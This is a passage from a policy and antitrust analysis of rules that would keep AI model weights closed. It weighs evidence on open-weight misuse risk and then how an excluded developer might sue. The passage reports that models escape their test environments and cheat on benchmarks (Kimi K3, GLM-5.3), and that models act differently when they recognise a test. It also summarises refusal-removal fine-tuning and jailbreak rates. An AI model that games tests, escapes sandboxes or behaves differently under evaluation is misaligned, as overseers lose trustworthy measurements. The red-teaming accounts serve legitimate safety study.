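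Others disagree about which mistake is worse. The Mercatus Center worries most about overdeterrence, in which companies abandon useful joint projects because they cannot tell whether a court will later call them unlawful. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the big AI companies' request for an exemption a ruse. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2026) favours private standards as a "second-best" approach, but it means voluntary ones that many kinds of participants develop in an open process. A standard that three labs wrote and their cloud partners enforced would not fit that description.

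Guidance would only partly reduce the uncertainty. The Justice Department can issue a business review letter stating whether it currently intends to challenge a company's plan. A favorable letter would reassure the labs about the government, but it could not overrule the engineers' case or stop an excluded developer from suing.

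## The technical case for and against restricting open weights

If an open-weight developer sued over a rule requiring closed weights, its experts would testify that open models add little to existing dangers, and experts for the rule's sponsors would say they add a lot. Both sides could cite published evidence. Most of it concerns hacking, which researchers tested repeatedly in 2026. Much less of it covers biological weapons, where the worst case is far worse.

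### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is only the danger that a release adds. Suppose criminals succeed in 100 attacks a year with the tools they have, and would succeed in 130 if a developer published a new model. The marginal risk is 30 attacks a year, even if the criminals switch to the new model for all 130.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned this idea into a six-step method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). The idea had already appeared in a policy brief, and *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises both the brief and the method. An analyst first specifies the threat, such as a criminal trying to break into hospital networks, and works out how large the risk would be without open models and what defences already exist. The analyst then presents evidence of the risk the release would add, considers how hard that added risk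 would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, bioweapons and scams. Most studies did not clearly show how much risk open models added. For example, a researcher might show that a model could explain a laboratory technique but not check what a student could learn from a search engine. The models were of the Llama 2 generation, so the finding is of little use in judging the danger today. But according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not compare open models systematically with existing tools and closed models.

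### What a developer loses by publishing

The case for restriction starts from the fact that a developer cannot undo a release. Even a limited release can become permanent. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and copies soon reached the public.

Users can also train away a model's safeguards. Developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can continue the training and teach it to comply. When OpenAI did this to its own open model, refusals fell to nearly zero and the model kept its general abilities. A criminal may not even need to do the training, because others publish "uncensored" versions of popular open models.

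Some open models have weak safeguards to begin with. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, so an opposing lawyer would question the comparison. But British and American government testers found a similar weakness in another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, which helped them develop attacks without resistance, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

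The developer of an open model usually cannot see how people use it, so nobody has a good count of its misuse. Closed labs publish reports on the criminals they catch, but those reports cover only their own services. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* notes that sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid the closed labs' monitoring. A small number of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that open models are safe, but since it is not evidence that they are dangerous, the sponsors would still have to show the danger some other way.

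### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI took a more direct approach in August 2025, before publishing its open-weight model gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as dangerous as a capable attacker could. They assumed the attacker could collect specialised data and spend at least a million dollars on computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. Using OpenAI's own training methods, they removed the model's refusals and then trained one version on biology and another on hacking.

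They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the danger level it calls High. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives beginners meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

The modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of four biology tests run by OpenAI, and lower on the other three. On four more tests from the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than a DeepSeek model with web access. The modified gpt-oss was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On most of the tests, another open model already scored about as well as the unmodified gpt-oss.

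Training the hacking version on 264 puzzles from security competitions barely improved it. It stayed below o3 on every test, and neither model could break through any of five simulated computer networks without hints. The hacking version failed mostly because it managed its time badly, struggled with its tools or gave up on good ideas too soon, problems that had little to do with security. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of a program, but would risk discovery on a live network.

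OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field. OpenAI then published the weights.

This is a better design than testing a model only as released, because it measures what an attacker could turn the model into. The study has limits that an expert witness would have to concede. OpenAI was judging a product it wanted to release. The training data contained no previously unknown flaws in real software, and most of the tests used harmless stand-ins for the difficult steps in an attack. Wallace and colleagues did not give the other open models the same extra training. That probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, so correcting for it would strengthen the case for release.

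The study's results apply to one model in the summer of 2025, and models' hacking ability has changed greatly since. Fasano and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 can build complete, working attacks on its own. A developer could cite the study as a method for testing a new model, but not as evidence that today's open models are harmless.

Wallace and colleagues also warned that marginal risk can mislead when many developers release models one after another. Suppose a standard lets a developer publish any model that scores less than five points above the best existing open model on a hacking test. Ten successive releases that each add four points would all comply, but together they would raise the best open score from 40 to 80. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend considering a model's absolute danger as well.

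### What attackers use

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) says the agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to freely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The software, written for security testing, lets an AI model carry out an attack in many steps. The resellers sell illicit access to models that run on someone else's computers, presumably including closed ones.

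A sponsor's expert would stress the open models, and the developer's expert would stress the resellers. The agency's account does not give the number of attackers who used each, or show what attackers would have done without open models. If 600 of 1,000 attacks used open models, but the attackers could have done the same damage in 500 of those by buying resold access, open weights added only 100 attacks. Nobody appears to have published the real figures.

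The NCSC also said that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. AI mainly made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. This weakens the claim that open models give attackers a new power, but lower costs can cause serious harm by themselves. Attackers who would not have spent a week of skilled work on a hospital may target it if the attack takes only an hour of computing.

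A test with the Firefox web browser shows how cheap some attacks have become. Firefox's developers publish their code, so a fix for a security flaw can appear there before users receive the update. In the meantime, an attacker can study the fix, work out the flaw and exploit it. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, and that a victim would only have to click once. This is strong evidence of what an open model can do, but weaker evidence of marginal risk, because a closed model might do the same for anyone who got past its safeguards.

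After October's run of serious software flaws, Lambert (2026), a prominent writer on open models, reconsidered his views in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He described the flaws as the moment when AI's cyber risks "started to materialize". He also thought the strain on emergency security teams looked like a sign that the system was working, since more people were now repairing the internet. His remark about risks materializing covers AI models in general, so it does not show how much open weights added to those risks.

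### The case for open release

Attackers have used closed models too. In autumn 2025 Anthropic reported a cyber espionage campaign that Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes as the first large one conducted almost entirely by AI. Mishcon de Reya says a state-sponsored actor turned Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into an autonomous attack platform. The sponsors of a closed-weights rule could answer that Anthropic at least detected the campaign. If the attackers had run an open model on their own machines, its developer could not have seen what they were doing.

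Closed weights are files on a company's computers, so thieves can steal them. A lab cannot recall a stolen copy, just as it cannot recall a published one, and defenders may not know that the thief has it. But if the thief keeps the file private, only one group has it, whereas publication makes it available to everyone. The possibility of theft therefore weakens the case for closed weights but does not eliminate it, and a standard that required closed weights but not good security would make little sense.

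Outsiders can learn things from published weights that they cannot learn through a company's service. They can examine how a model works inside, alter it to see what changes, and repeat an experiment on the same version years later. Kapoor and colleagues point out that closed developers regularly retire old models, so researchers can lose access to the model they were studying. In OpenAI's own study, Wallace and colleagues relied on being able to download competitors' open models and test them. Open models may also make society less dependent on a few systems. If thousands of companies use the same closed model, a single fault in it affects them all.

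Open weights also help defenders, and Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help people secure their systems. A bank can have an open model search its private code for flaws without showing the code to anyone. But developers can also help defenders without publishing weights. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to a closed model, Claude Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. The drawback for everyone else was that Anthropic chose who took part.

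### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

If users can strip out refusals after release, a developer might do better never to teach the model the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data and training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge.

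The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. Safeguards added after training mostly failed within a few dozen steps. The filtering caused no observed loss of unrelated abilities. However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt or through a search tool. Filtering is therefore a bigger obstacle for a beginner who relies on the model's own knowledge than for an expert who already has the right documents.

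OpenAI's experience suggests that mild filtering achieves little. The company roughly halved the amount of some biology material in gpt-oss's training data, but the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model without that reduction.

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a far larger model, in October 2026, it said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data so that the open release would not extend what freely available models can do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of the company's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

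| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the cyberattack material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a competing open model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over the model's predecessor, Kimi K3, so the released model was still much better at hacking. On these numbers, the release added little marginal risk, because DeepSeek's open model already did better.

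A later test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives a different impression. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares the two models on three new simulated networks. Despite the cuts, Kimi was the first open-weight model to match Claude Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June, although neither finished the hardest network. By AISI's measure, though not by Moonshot's own, the release advanced what anyone can download. Experts who chose different tests could therefore honestly disagree about its marginal risk.

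Filtering probably works better for biology than for hacking. Many dangerous tasks in biology require specific facts, which a developer can leave out of the training data. Hacking draws heavily on general skill at programming and at working through long tasks, which a developer cannot remove without ruining the model for ordinary programmers. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss failed mostly because it lacked that skill. But Kimi has more than 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and nobody appears to have shown publicly that filtering works as well at that size.

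### A lag of months

Open models trail closed ones in hacking by roughly half a year. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October estimate for Epoch AI, Lee and Barry (2026) found that the best open model, GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The lag in general ability is shorter. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December.

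Sponsors of a rule can treat the lag as time to prepare. Suppose defenders with early access to a closed model can repair 1,500 serious flaws a month. With a six-month lag, they can repair 9,000 before criminals can download an equally good model, but with a three-month lag, only 4,500. AISI describes the lag as advance notice of when dangerous abilities will become available without a closed developer's protections. If a rule could lengthen the lag, the extra months would be valuable.

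The excluded developer can reply that a rule keeping one model closed permanently prevents only a few months of harm, because another developer will soon publish an equivalent model. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, made a similar argument in June about attempts to limit who could use the strongest closed models.

Both arguments depend on how much the rule would change the lag, which the published estimates do not measure. The effect depends heavily on which country the best open models come from. Raschka put the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind the closed models, compared with 93 for Moonshot's Kimi. If a standard stopped every American company from publishing weights and Moonshot ignored it, the lag would still be 93 days. American customers would lose their domestic open models, and criminals would go on using Kimi, even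 if the main cloud companies refused to host it.

The lag supports a temporary restriction better than a permanent one. A developer whose model is far ahead of other open models could reasonably delay releasing the weights while defenders use the model to repair software. Keeping the model closed protects almost nobody once equally capable weights are available elsewhere.

### Whether evaluations predict harm

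A standard could also require evaluations, but their scores are an imperfect guide to what will happen after release.

Some tests make a model look safer than it is. On one biology test, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but a version OpenAI had modified scored higher than human experts, who got about 20%. A rule based on the released model's score would not have accounted for this ability.

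Models are also getting better at telling a test from real use, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and always refuses to help with an attack in those, but otherwise agrees half the time. Testers would see it help in 10% of cases, while a criminal whose requests looked real would get help in 50%.

Test recognition matters most in tests of whether a model is willing to cause harm. In tests of what it can do, an evaluator who has the weights can first train away the refusals, as OpenAI did. The model might still underperform, but outsiders can repeat the work with other methods. They can rarely do that with a closed model, so test recognition is a poor reason to treat open models as more uncertain than closed ones.

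Other tests overstate a model's skill because the model cheats. Constantin recounts that in August Kimi K3 broke out of its test environment and found a benchmark's answers online. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports similar conduct in tests by the security company Irregular. Although cheating inflates the score, a model that escapes its test environment to cheat is still worrying.

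Even an accurate test score leaves out much of what determines harm. A beginner with perfect written instructions may still fail in a laboratory. An attacker may get much more out of a model than the testers did, and Booz Allen argues that testing models in isolation understates the risk because attackers combine them with other tools. Those tools will improve, so weights that look harmless at release may become more useful to criminals later. Harm also depends on the victim's defenses. According to the NCSC, a model that solves 81% of hacking tasks might fail against a well-maintained network but do great damage to a neglected one.

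Evaluations are therefore more reliable for comparing models and ruling out serious danger than for predicting how many people a model will harm. If a skilled team tries hard to make a model dangerous and fails, the developer has a good reason to release it. A high score for dangerous capabilities is a good reason to look more closely and perhaps delay release, but it does not by itself show that the model would do more harm than those already available.

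### Training compute as a measure of danger

Training compute has become a poor measure of danger, but it is a convenient way to decide which developers must run tests. It is easy to measure, and developers know roughly how much they will use before the model exists.

Models trained with about the same compute can learn different things. *Deep Ignorance* compared models of the same size trained on filtered and unfiltered data, and only those trained on unfiltered data had learned much about biological threats. A compute threshold would have treated them identically. It would also cover a weather-forecasting model trained with enough compute.

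The compute needed for a given ability also falls over time. If it falls by two-thirds a year, an ability that first required 3 × 10^26 operations would require 10^26 after a year and about 3 × 10^25 after two, well below the state laws' threshold. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best AI performance from a year or less earlier. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models could eventually reach their High level of danger.

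The original training compute figure also excludes computing done after release. At the chip prices used earlier, $1 million buys an attacker about 7 × 10^23 operations of extra training, less than 1% of the state threshold. That may be enough to remove a model's safeguards and improve it for one purpose. Attackers can also use more computing power on each attack by letting the model try repeatedly.

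Training compute is still a useful indicator of risk at the extremes. A model trained with a ten-thousandth of the compute that leading labs use is unlikely to be more dangerous than every existing open model, unless its developer copied the abilities of a larger one. So there is a reasonable technical basis for requiring tests above a compute threshold, but very little for using the threshold alone to decide which weights must stay closed.

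### Where a closed-weights rule is well founded

The evidence supports different answers for different hazards and levels of ability.

| Hazard | What the model can do | Basis for requiring closed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Nothing dangerous, even after determined modification | None |
| Hacking | No more than existing open models | Thin |
| Hacking | Much more than existing open models | Good for a delay, weak for a permanent ban |
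| Biological weapons | Too little to help a beginner | Thin |
| Biological weapons | Gives a beginner real help, even after filtering | Good |
| AI acting beyond human control | Unclear | Evidence missing |

For hacking, the case for the rule is strongest when a model is clearly more capable than anything people can already download. The Firefox test and the NCSC's account show that open models make real attacks cheap, and defenders can benefit from a few months' delay. The case is much weaker for a model that only matches Kimi or DeepSeek, because attackers already have those. Sponsors could still argue that many small advances add up to a danger, but that argument better supports a limit on absolute capability, with the same tests for every developer, than a ban on one developer's model.

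For biological weapons, a rule can be reasonable with less certainty, because one successful attack could kill a great many people. The rule should depend on tests of a modified model, as in OpenAI's study. If a developer can show that thorough filtering keeps the model from helping beginners, much of the reason for restricting its weights disappears.

The public evidence on biology is old or limited. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as High in biology in July 2025. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on biology and hacking tasks, and that the model refused none of the hazardous ones. Some open models have therefore probably come close to the High level in 2026. But no public study appears to have tested one as thoroughly as OpenAI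 tested gpt-oss, or compared how far beginners get in a laboratory with an open model, a closed model or neither. It would help for a sponsor that wanted to restrict open weights on this ground to commission such a study first.

There is even less evidence on AI that improves itself or escapes human control. Wallace and colleagues left self-improvement out of their tests because they judged gpt-oss to be far below a dangerous level in 2025, which is weak evidence about current models. Keeping weights closed might help, since a developer can shut down its own service but not other people's copies. Nobody seems to have measured how much open release would add to the risk that the labs' own systems already create.

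## How a challenge by an excluded developer would run

An open-weight developer with good evidence that its model adds little danger can still lose before a judge considers that evidence. It first has to show that it is a proper plaintiff, and then describe an unlawful agreement without having seen the other side's documents.

Sandpiper is a hypothetical company with 30 employees in Pittsburgh. It publishes its models' weights for free and takes in $12 million a year. Of that, $9 million comes from running the models for customers on rented cloud computers, and $3 million comes from helping companies that run the models themselves. Its annual profit is $2 million.

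### Who may sue

The Clayton Act of 1914 lets anyone whose "business or property" suffers from an antitrust violation sue for three times the loss. The Supreme Court narrowed this right in *Brunswick v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977) by requiring plaintiffs to show an antitrust injury, which it defined as "injury of the type the antitrust laws were intended to prevent". Brunswick sold bowling equipment and took over bowling centres that had failed to pay for it. Rival centres sued because they would have earned more if the failing ones had closed, and they lost because the harm they complained of was having to compete.

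This rule defeats an obvious version of Sandpiper's claim. If the leading labs agree only to keep their own frontier weights closed, buyers lose any open models those labs might have published, but Sandpiper is unharmed and probably gains customers. Sandpiper suffers an antitrust injury only when something keeps its own models from buyers, for example when cloud hosts refuse them. Even then, its claim must exclude any sales it lost because Google cut prices.

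In *Associated General Contractors v. California State Council of Carpenters* (1983), the Court also rejected a suit by plaintiffs whose harm was too indirect. Unions said a builders' association had pressed landowners and contractors to hire non-union firms. The unions were neither customers nor competitors in the market where the pressure occurred, and their losses were speculative. Sandpiper should pass this test easily because it competes with the labs and the refusal harms it directly, but its employees and investors would fail. A university group that publishes weights but sells nothing would struggle to claim damages, though it might get an injunction if the standard threatened to raise its computing bills.

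### Describing an agreement

In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone and internet customers accused the regional phone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. They relied mainly on the fact that the companies had all stayed out. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough, because each company could have had its own reasons. A complaint must give facts that plausibly suggest an agreement before the plaintiff can demand the defendants' emails.

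A written standard solves part of this problem, since the labs would have adopted it together. It would be harder to prove that the cloud hosts agreed with one another. Sandpiper would probably sue in northern California, where federal judges follow the Ninth Circuit, whose decision in *In re Musical Instruments* (2015) would hurt its case. Guitar Center, a large retailer, had pressed several guitar makers to set minimum advertised prices. The makers adopted similar policies and attended the same trade association meetings. The court upheld the dismissal of the claim that they had agreed with one another, because each could simply have been giving in to an important customer.

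Sandpiper would need more than similar refusals to show that the hosts had agreed to act together. It would help if five hosts that had sold open models for years all dropped them in the same week and explained the decision in the same words. It would also help if they gave up a lot of income, which companies seldom do without a reason. But Google sells its own closed models, Amazon has invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, so each has its own reason to prefer closed models.

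The task is much easier when there is a contract to point to. When Elon Musk's companies X and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in 2025, they could cite the deal that put ChatGPT into Apple's products. According to JURIST's *X targets Apple and OpenAI in antitrust lawsuit*, they called the deal exclusive and alleged that Apple had a 65% share of US smartphones and OpenAI an 80% share of generative AI chatbots. A clause in a lab's cloud contract that barred the host from serving uncertified models would give Sandpiper a similar starting point.

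### When the cloud hosts refuse the model

Sandpiper would have its strongest case if the leading labs agreed that frontier weights must stay closed and the main cloud hosts then refused to run any frontier model with public weights, including Sandpiper's. Even then, the judge would probably apply the rule of reason.

Sandpiper would first identify a market, such as AI for routine business tasks, and show how customers fared in it. Customers who had paid 15 cents per million tokens might now be paying 40 cents for a closed model that does the work no better. This should be fairly easy to prove once Sandpiper can get the hosts' billing records. The labs would answer that nobody can recall published weights. That answer is weak if Sandpiper's model is no better at hacking or biology than models people can already download, and Sandpiper can propose that the hosts refuse only models that fail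 a test.

On those facts, Sandpiper would probably win if it proved that the hosts had acted together, and would probably lose if a fair test had found that its model gives beginners real help with biological weapons.

Sandpiper's case is weakest on whether the hosts joined the agreement. A jury might find that each host read the standard, worried about being blamed for an attack, and decided independently. The hosts would then resemble the oil companies in *Consolidated* that relied on the API monogram. That would leave only an agreement among the labs about their own weights, which does not harm Sandpiper.

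### What Sandpiper could win

Damages are based on lost profits, not lost revenue. Without the hosts, Sandpiper loses $9 million a year in revenue but saves $5 million on computing and support. It also loses $1 million a year in profit from other work, so its total profit falls by $5 million a year. If the case takes two years, the loss is $10 million, which is trebled to an award of $30 million, plus reasonable attorney's fees. Courts accept a sensible estimate when the violation made precise proof impossible, but a start-up that has never made a profit has little evidence to support one.

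Each defendant is liable for the whole award, and in *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981) the Supreme Court held that a defendant who pays cannot make the others contribute. Courts subtract settlements after tripling the damages. If one host settles early for $6 million, the rest still owe $24 million, and Sandpiper may collect all of it from any one of them. This gives every defendant a good reason to settle before the others do.

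The standards body might owe less. Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC, points out that Congress limited damages for standards organisations. A qualifying body that notifies the government of its work owes only the actual loss, here $10 million. The limit does not cover companies that help write the standard and stand to gain from it, so the labs would still face damages of $30 million.

Sandpiper is losing $3 million a year, so damages awarded after two years would be of little use to it. It would want a preliminary injunction, an order that keeps its models on the hosts' computers until trial. It would have to show that it is likely to win and likely to suffer harm that money cannot repair, and the judge would also weigh the hardship to each side and the public interest. The judge would therefore consider the labs' safety argument in the first weeks, on incomplete evidence, when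 judges are most likely to be cautious. Sandpiper could improve its chances by asking only for the return of models that are already public.

A final injunction may also leave Sandpiper without a host. The court can forbid the hosts from jointly refusing it, but each would normally remain free to refuse independently. Judges can order more to undo the effects of a violation, but they dislike supervising whom a company does business with.

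Sandpiper has four years from the injury to sue for damages. Concealment can extend that period, which matters because evidence of manipulation may surface late, as it did in *Hydrolevel*.

### When everyone must pay for the same evaluation

Now suppose the labs' standard allows open weights but requires a $3 million outside evaluation before every release, whatever the developer's size. Large customers accept only evaluated models. Sandpiper releases two models a year, and evaluating them would cost $6 million, three times its profit, so it stops releasing new models.

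The agreement is easy to plead this time because it is a published rule, but Sandpiper still has to name the companies that made it. In *NSS Labs*, one vendor could say it had voted against the standard, and a lab that voted against this rule would say the same.

Sandpiper would probably lose, and the weakest part of its case is harm to competition. Its customers can move to DeepSeek or Meta's open model, and a fixed cost paid before release does not necessarily raise anyone's price. A judge might well dismiss the case without considering whether the evaluation is any good. If customers each decided independently to require the evaluation, Sandpiper would have trouble showing that the standard excluded anybody.

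Sandpiper's case is stronger if the evaluation drives out many developers at once. Suppose 60 leave, and prices stop falling in the markets they served, such as models for small hospitals or rare languages, but keep falling elsewhere. Economists could compare the two groups of markets to estimate what the standard cost buyers. Sandpiper could then propose a cheap screening test as the less restrictive alternative.

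The record of how the labs chose the rule would also matter. If their own engineers had recommended screening, and executives rejected it after seeing a list of the companies that screening would keep in business, the safety reason would look like a pretext. Sandpiper would still have to prove harm to buyers, because a bad motive does not prove that harm.

Cost would discourage many such lawsuits. If lawyers and economists charge $8 million to take the case to trial, and the excluded developer estimates a one-in-ten chance of winning $30 million, its expected award is $3 million. A plaintiff recovers its fees only if it wins. Several small developers could share the expense, or they could complain to the Justice Department or the FTC. Either agency can investigate at no cost to the developers but may decide not to.

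### When one lab acts alone

Suppose instead that a single lab refuses to let Sandpiper use its best model, or forbids it to train on the model's outputs, and gives safety as the reason. Because the labs have no joint rule, Sandpiper's natural claim is monopolization under Section 2.

Sandpiper would need to show that the defendant has monopoly power. Courts have no fixed threshold, but a market share of about two-thirds usually supports the claim and a third does not. Menlo Ventures estimated Anthropic's share of the business market at 40% at the end of 2025, which would normally be too low. X and xAI allege that OpenAI has 80% of the consumer chatbot market, which could be enough, although Sandpiper sells to businesses. Sandpiper could also claim attempted monopolization, which requires a dangerous probability of gaining monopoly power rather than monopoly power itself, so a smaller share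 can be enough.

Even a monopolist seldom has a duty to deal with its competitors. The main exception is *Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands Skiing* (1985). One company owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado, and had for years sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, Highlands. It ended the arrangement and refused to sell Highlands lift tickets even at full retail price. Highlands' share of the local market fell from about 20% to 11% in four years. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict of $2.5 million, tripled to $7.5 million, because the larger company had turned down income and annoyed its own customers for no apparent reason except to hurt a smaller rival.

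Nineteen years later, in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Court described *Aspen* as "at or near the outer boundary" of Section 2. An AT&T customer complained that Verizon gave competing phone companies poor access to its network. Verizon had never shared the network voluntarily. The Court feared that forced sharing would make companies less willing to build valuable things and leave judges setting prices and terms.

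The Ninth Circuit turned this into three requirements in *FTC v. Qualcomm* (2020), which concerned a chip maker's refusal to license patents to competitors. The defendant must have ended a voluntary and profitable course of dealing, its only conceivable purpose in doing so must have been to give up short-term profit to exclude competitors, and it must already sell the product to similar customers.

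Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview would be hard for an excluded developer to challenge under antitrust law. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software, and cited its hacking ability as the reason for the limit. An excluded developer could not claim that Anthropic had stopped supplying it, because it had never bought the model. The hacking ability is an obvious reason for caution, and a company that wants to train a competing model is not in the same position as a security team looking for flaws. In June Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale with added safeguards, which makes the restriction look even less like a plan to exclude competitors.

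The developer could argue that Anthropic helped some of its competitors' products and not others. If the selected organisations had included every large closed lab and no open-weight developer of comparable skill, the selection would raise suspicion, but it would not create a duty to deal.

Distillation bans come closer to *Aspen* in one respect, because a lab may cut off a paying customer. Suppose Sandpiper has been buying 20 billion tokens a year at $10 per million, and the lab ends the $200,000 account after finding that Sandpiper trains on the outputs. The lab has given up income because its customer was becoming a competitor, and Sandpiper would call that exclusion. The lab would say that a company that spends billions on a model need not sell access to people who will copy it for $200,000. After *Trinko*, courts would very probably side with the lab, and they could do so without deciding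 whether copying is dangerous.

A lab's terms of service are agreements with its customers, so Section 1 could also apply, and what the terms forbid would then matter. In *Lorain Journal v. United States* (1951), the Supreme Court held that a newspaper with near-total reach in its town acted unlawfully by refusing advertisements from businesses that also advertised on a new radio station. A ban on using anyone's open-weight models would be much more like the newspaper's policy than a ban on training competing models on the lab's outputs, which limits what customers do with the lab's own product.

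Sandpiper would probably lose this lawsuit at the first motion to dismiss. The biggest weakness in its case is that the defendant has no duty to deal with it, and a better safety expert would not change that. The analysis would be different if several labs shared a list of suspected distillers and agreed not to serve anyone on it, because that is a joint refusal to deal under Section 1.

### Whether a foreign developer could sue

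If Sandpiper were French or Chinese, it could still sue in a US court. The antitrust statutes define "persons" to include foreign corporations, and in *Pfizer v. Government of India* (1978) the Supreme Court allowed even foreign governments to sue for damages.

A foreign developer may be unable to recover for harm it suffers outside the United States. Under the Foreign Trade Antitrust Improvements Act of 1982, the Sherman Act generally covers purely foreign trade only if the conduct has a direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable effect in the United States and that effect gives rise to the claim. In *F. Hoffmann-La Roche v. Empagran* (2004), which involved a worldwide vitamin cartel, the Supreme Court held that foreign buyers could not sue in the United States over harm that was independent of the harm to Americans. If American cloud providers stop offering a Paris developer's model,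 and the developer loses $4 million in profit from US customers and $6 million from customers in Brazil, it can claim the $4 million. It could claim the $6 million only by showing that the US effect directly caused the loss in Brazil.

A Chinese developer would face further obstacles. American hosts could say they dropped its models because of security worries about China rather than the standard. The developer would also have to hand over its documents, but Chinese law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to a foreign court without official approval. If it cannot produce its training records, it may lose for that reason alone.

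### *Buist v. Anthropic*

Subscribers have already sued the labs over safety cooperation, though on a different theory than an excluded developer would use. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in the federal court for northern California. The defendants are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. The plaintiffs live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, and want to represent paid subscribers nationwide. Their only claim, under Section 1, is that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of their models.

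Most of the alleged agreement took place in public on 12 September, the day Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) sets out the plaintiffs' account. Within about an hour, Musk wrote "Dario is right". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then agreed and committed his company to the plan's first step, and Hassabis called the essay the right path forward. The plaintiffs also allege that company representatives had been meeting in a working group since July.

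The plaintiffs have no internal documents or confidential witnesses. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that every factual source is an executive's public statement or a press report. The plaintiffs emphasize the order of events. Amodei wrote that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun weeks earlier. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew the risk. That is weak evidence, since a careful company also asks for permission when it thinks its plans are lawful.

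The public statements may be enough to survive a motion to dismiss under *Twombly*. In 2016 a federal judge in Washington let passengers proceed with a claim that four airlines had agreed to limit the number of seats they flew, based partly on executives' public remarks about "discipline". But endorsing a slowdown is different from promising a competitor to slow down. Altman's commitment to a first step is the most useful statement for the plaintiffs, though the defendants will presumably say he was describing OpenAI's own policy.

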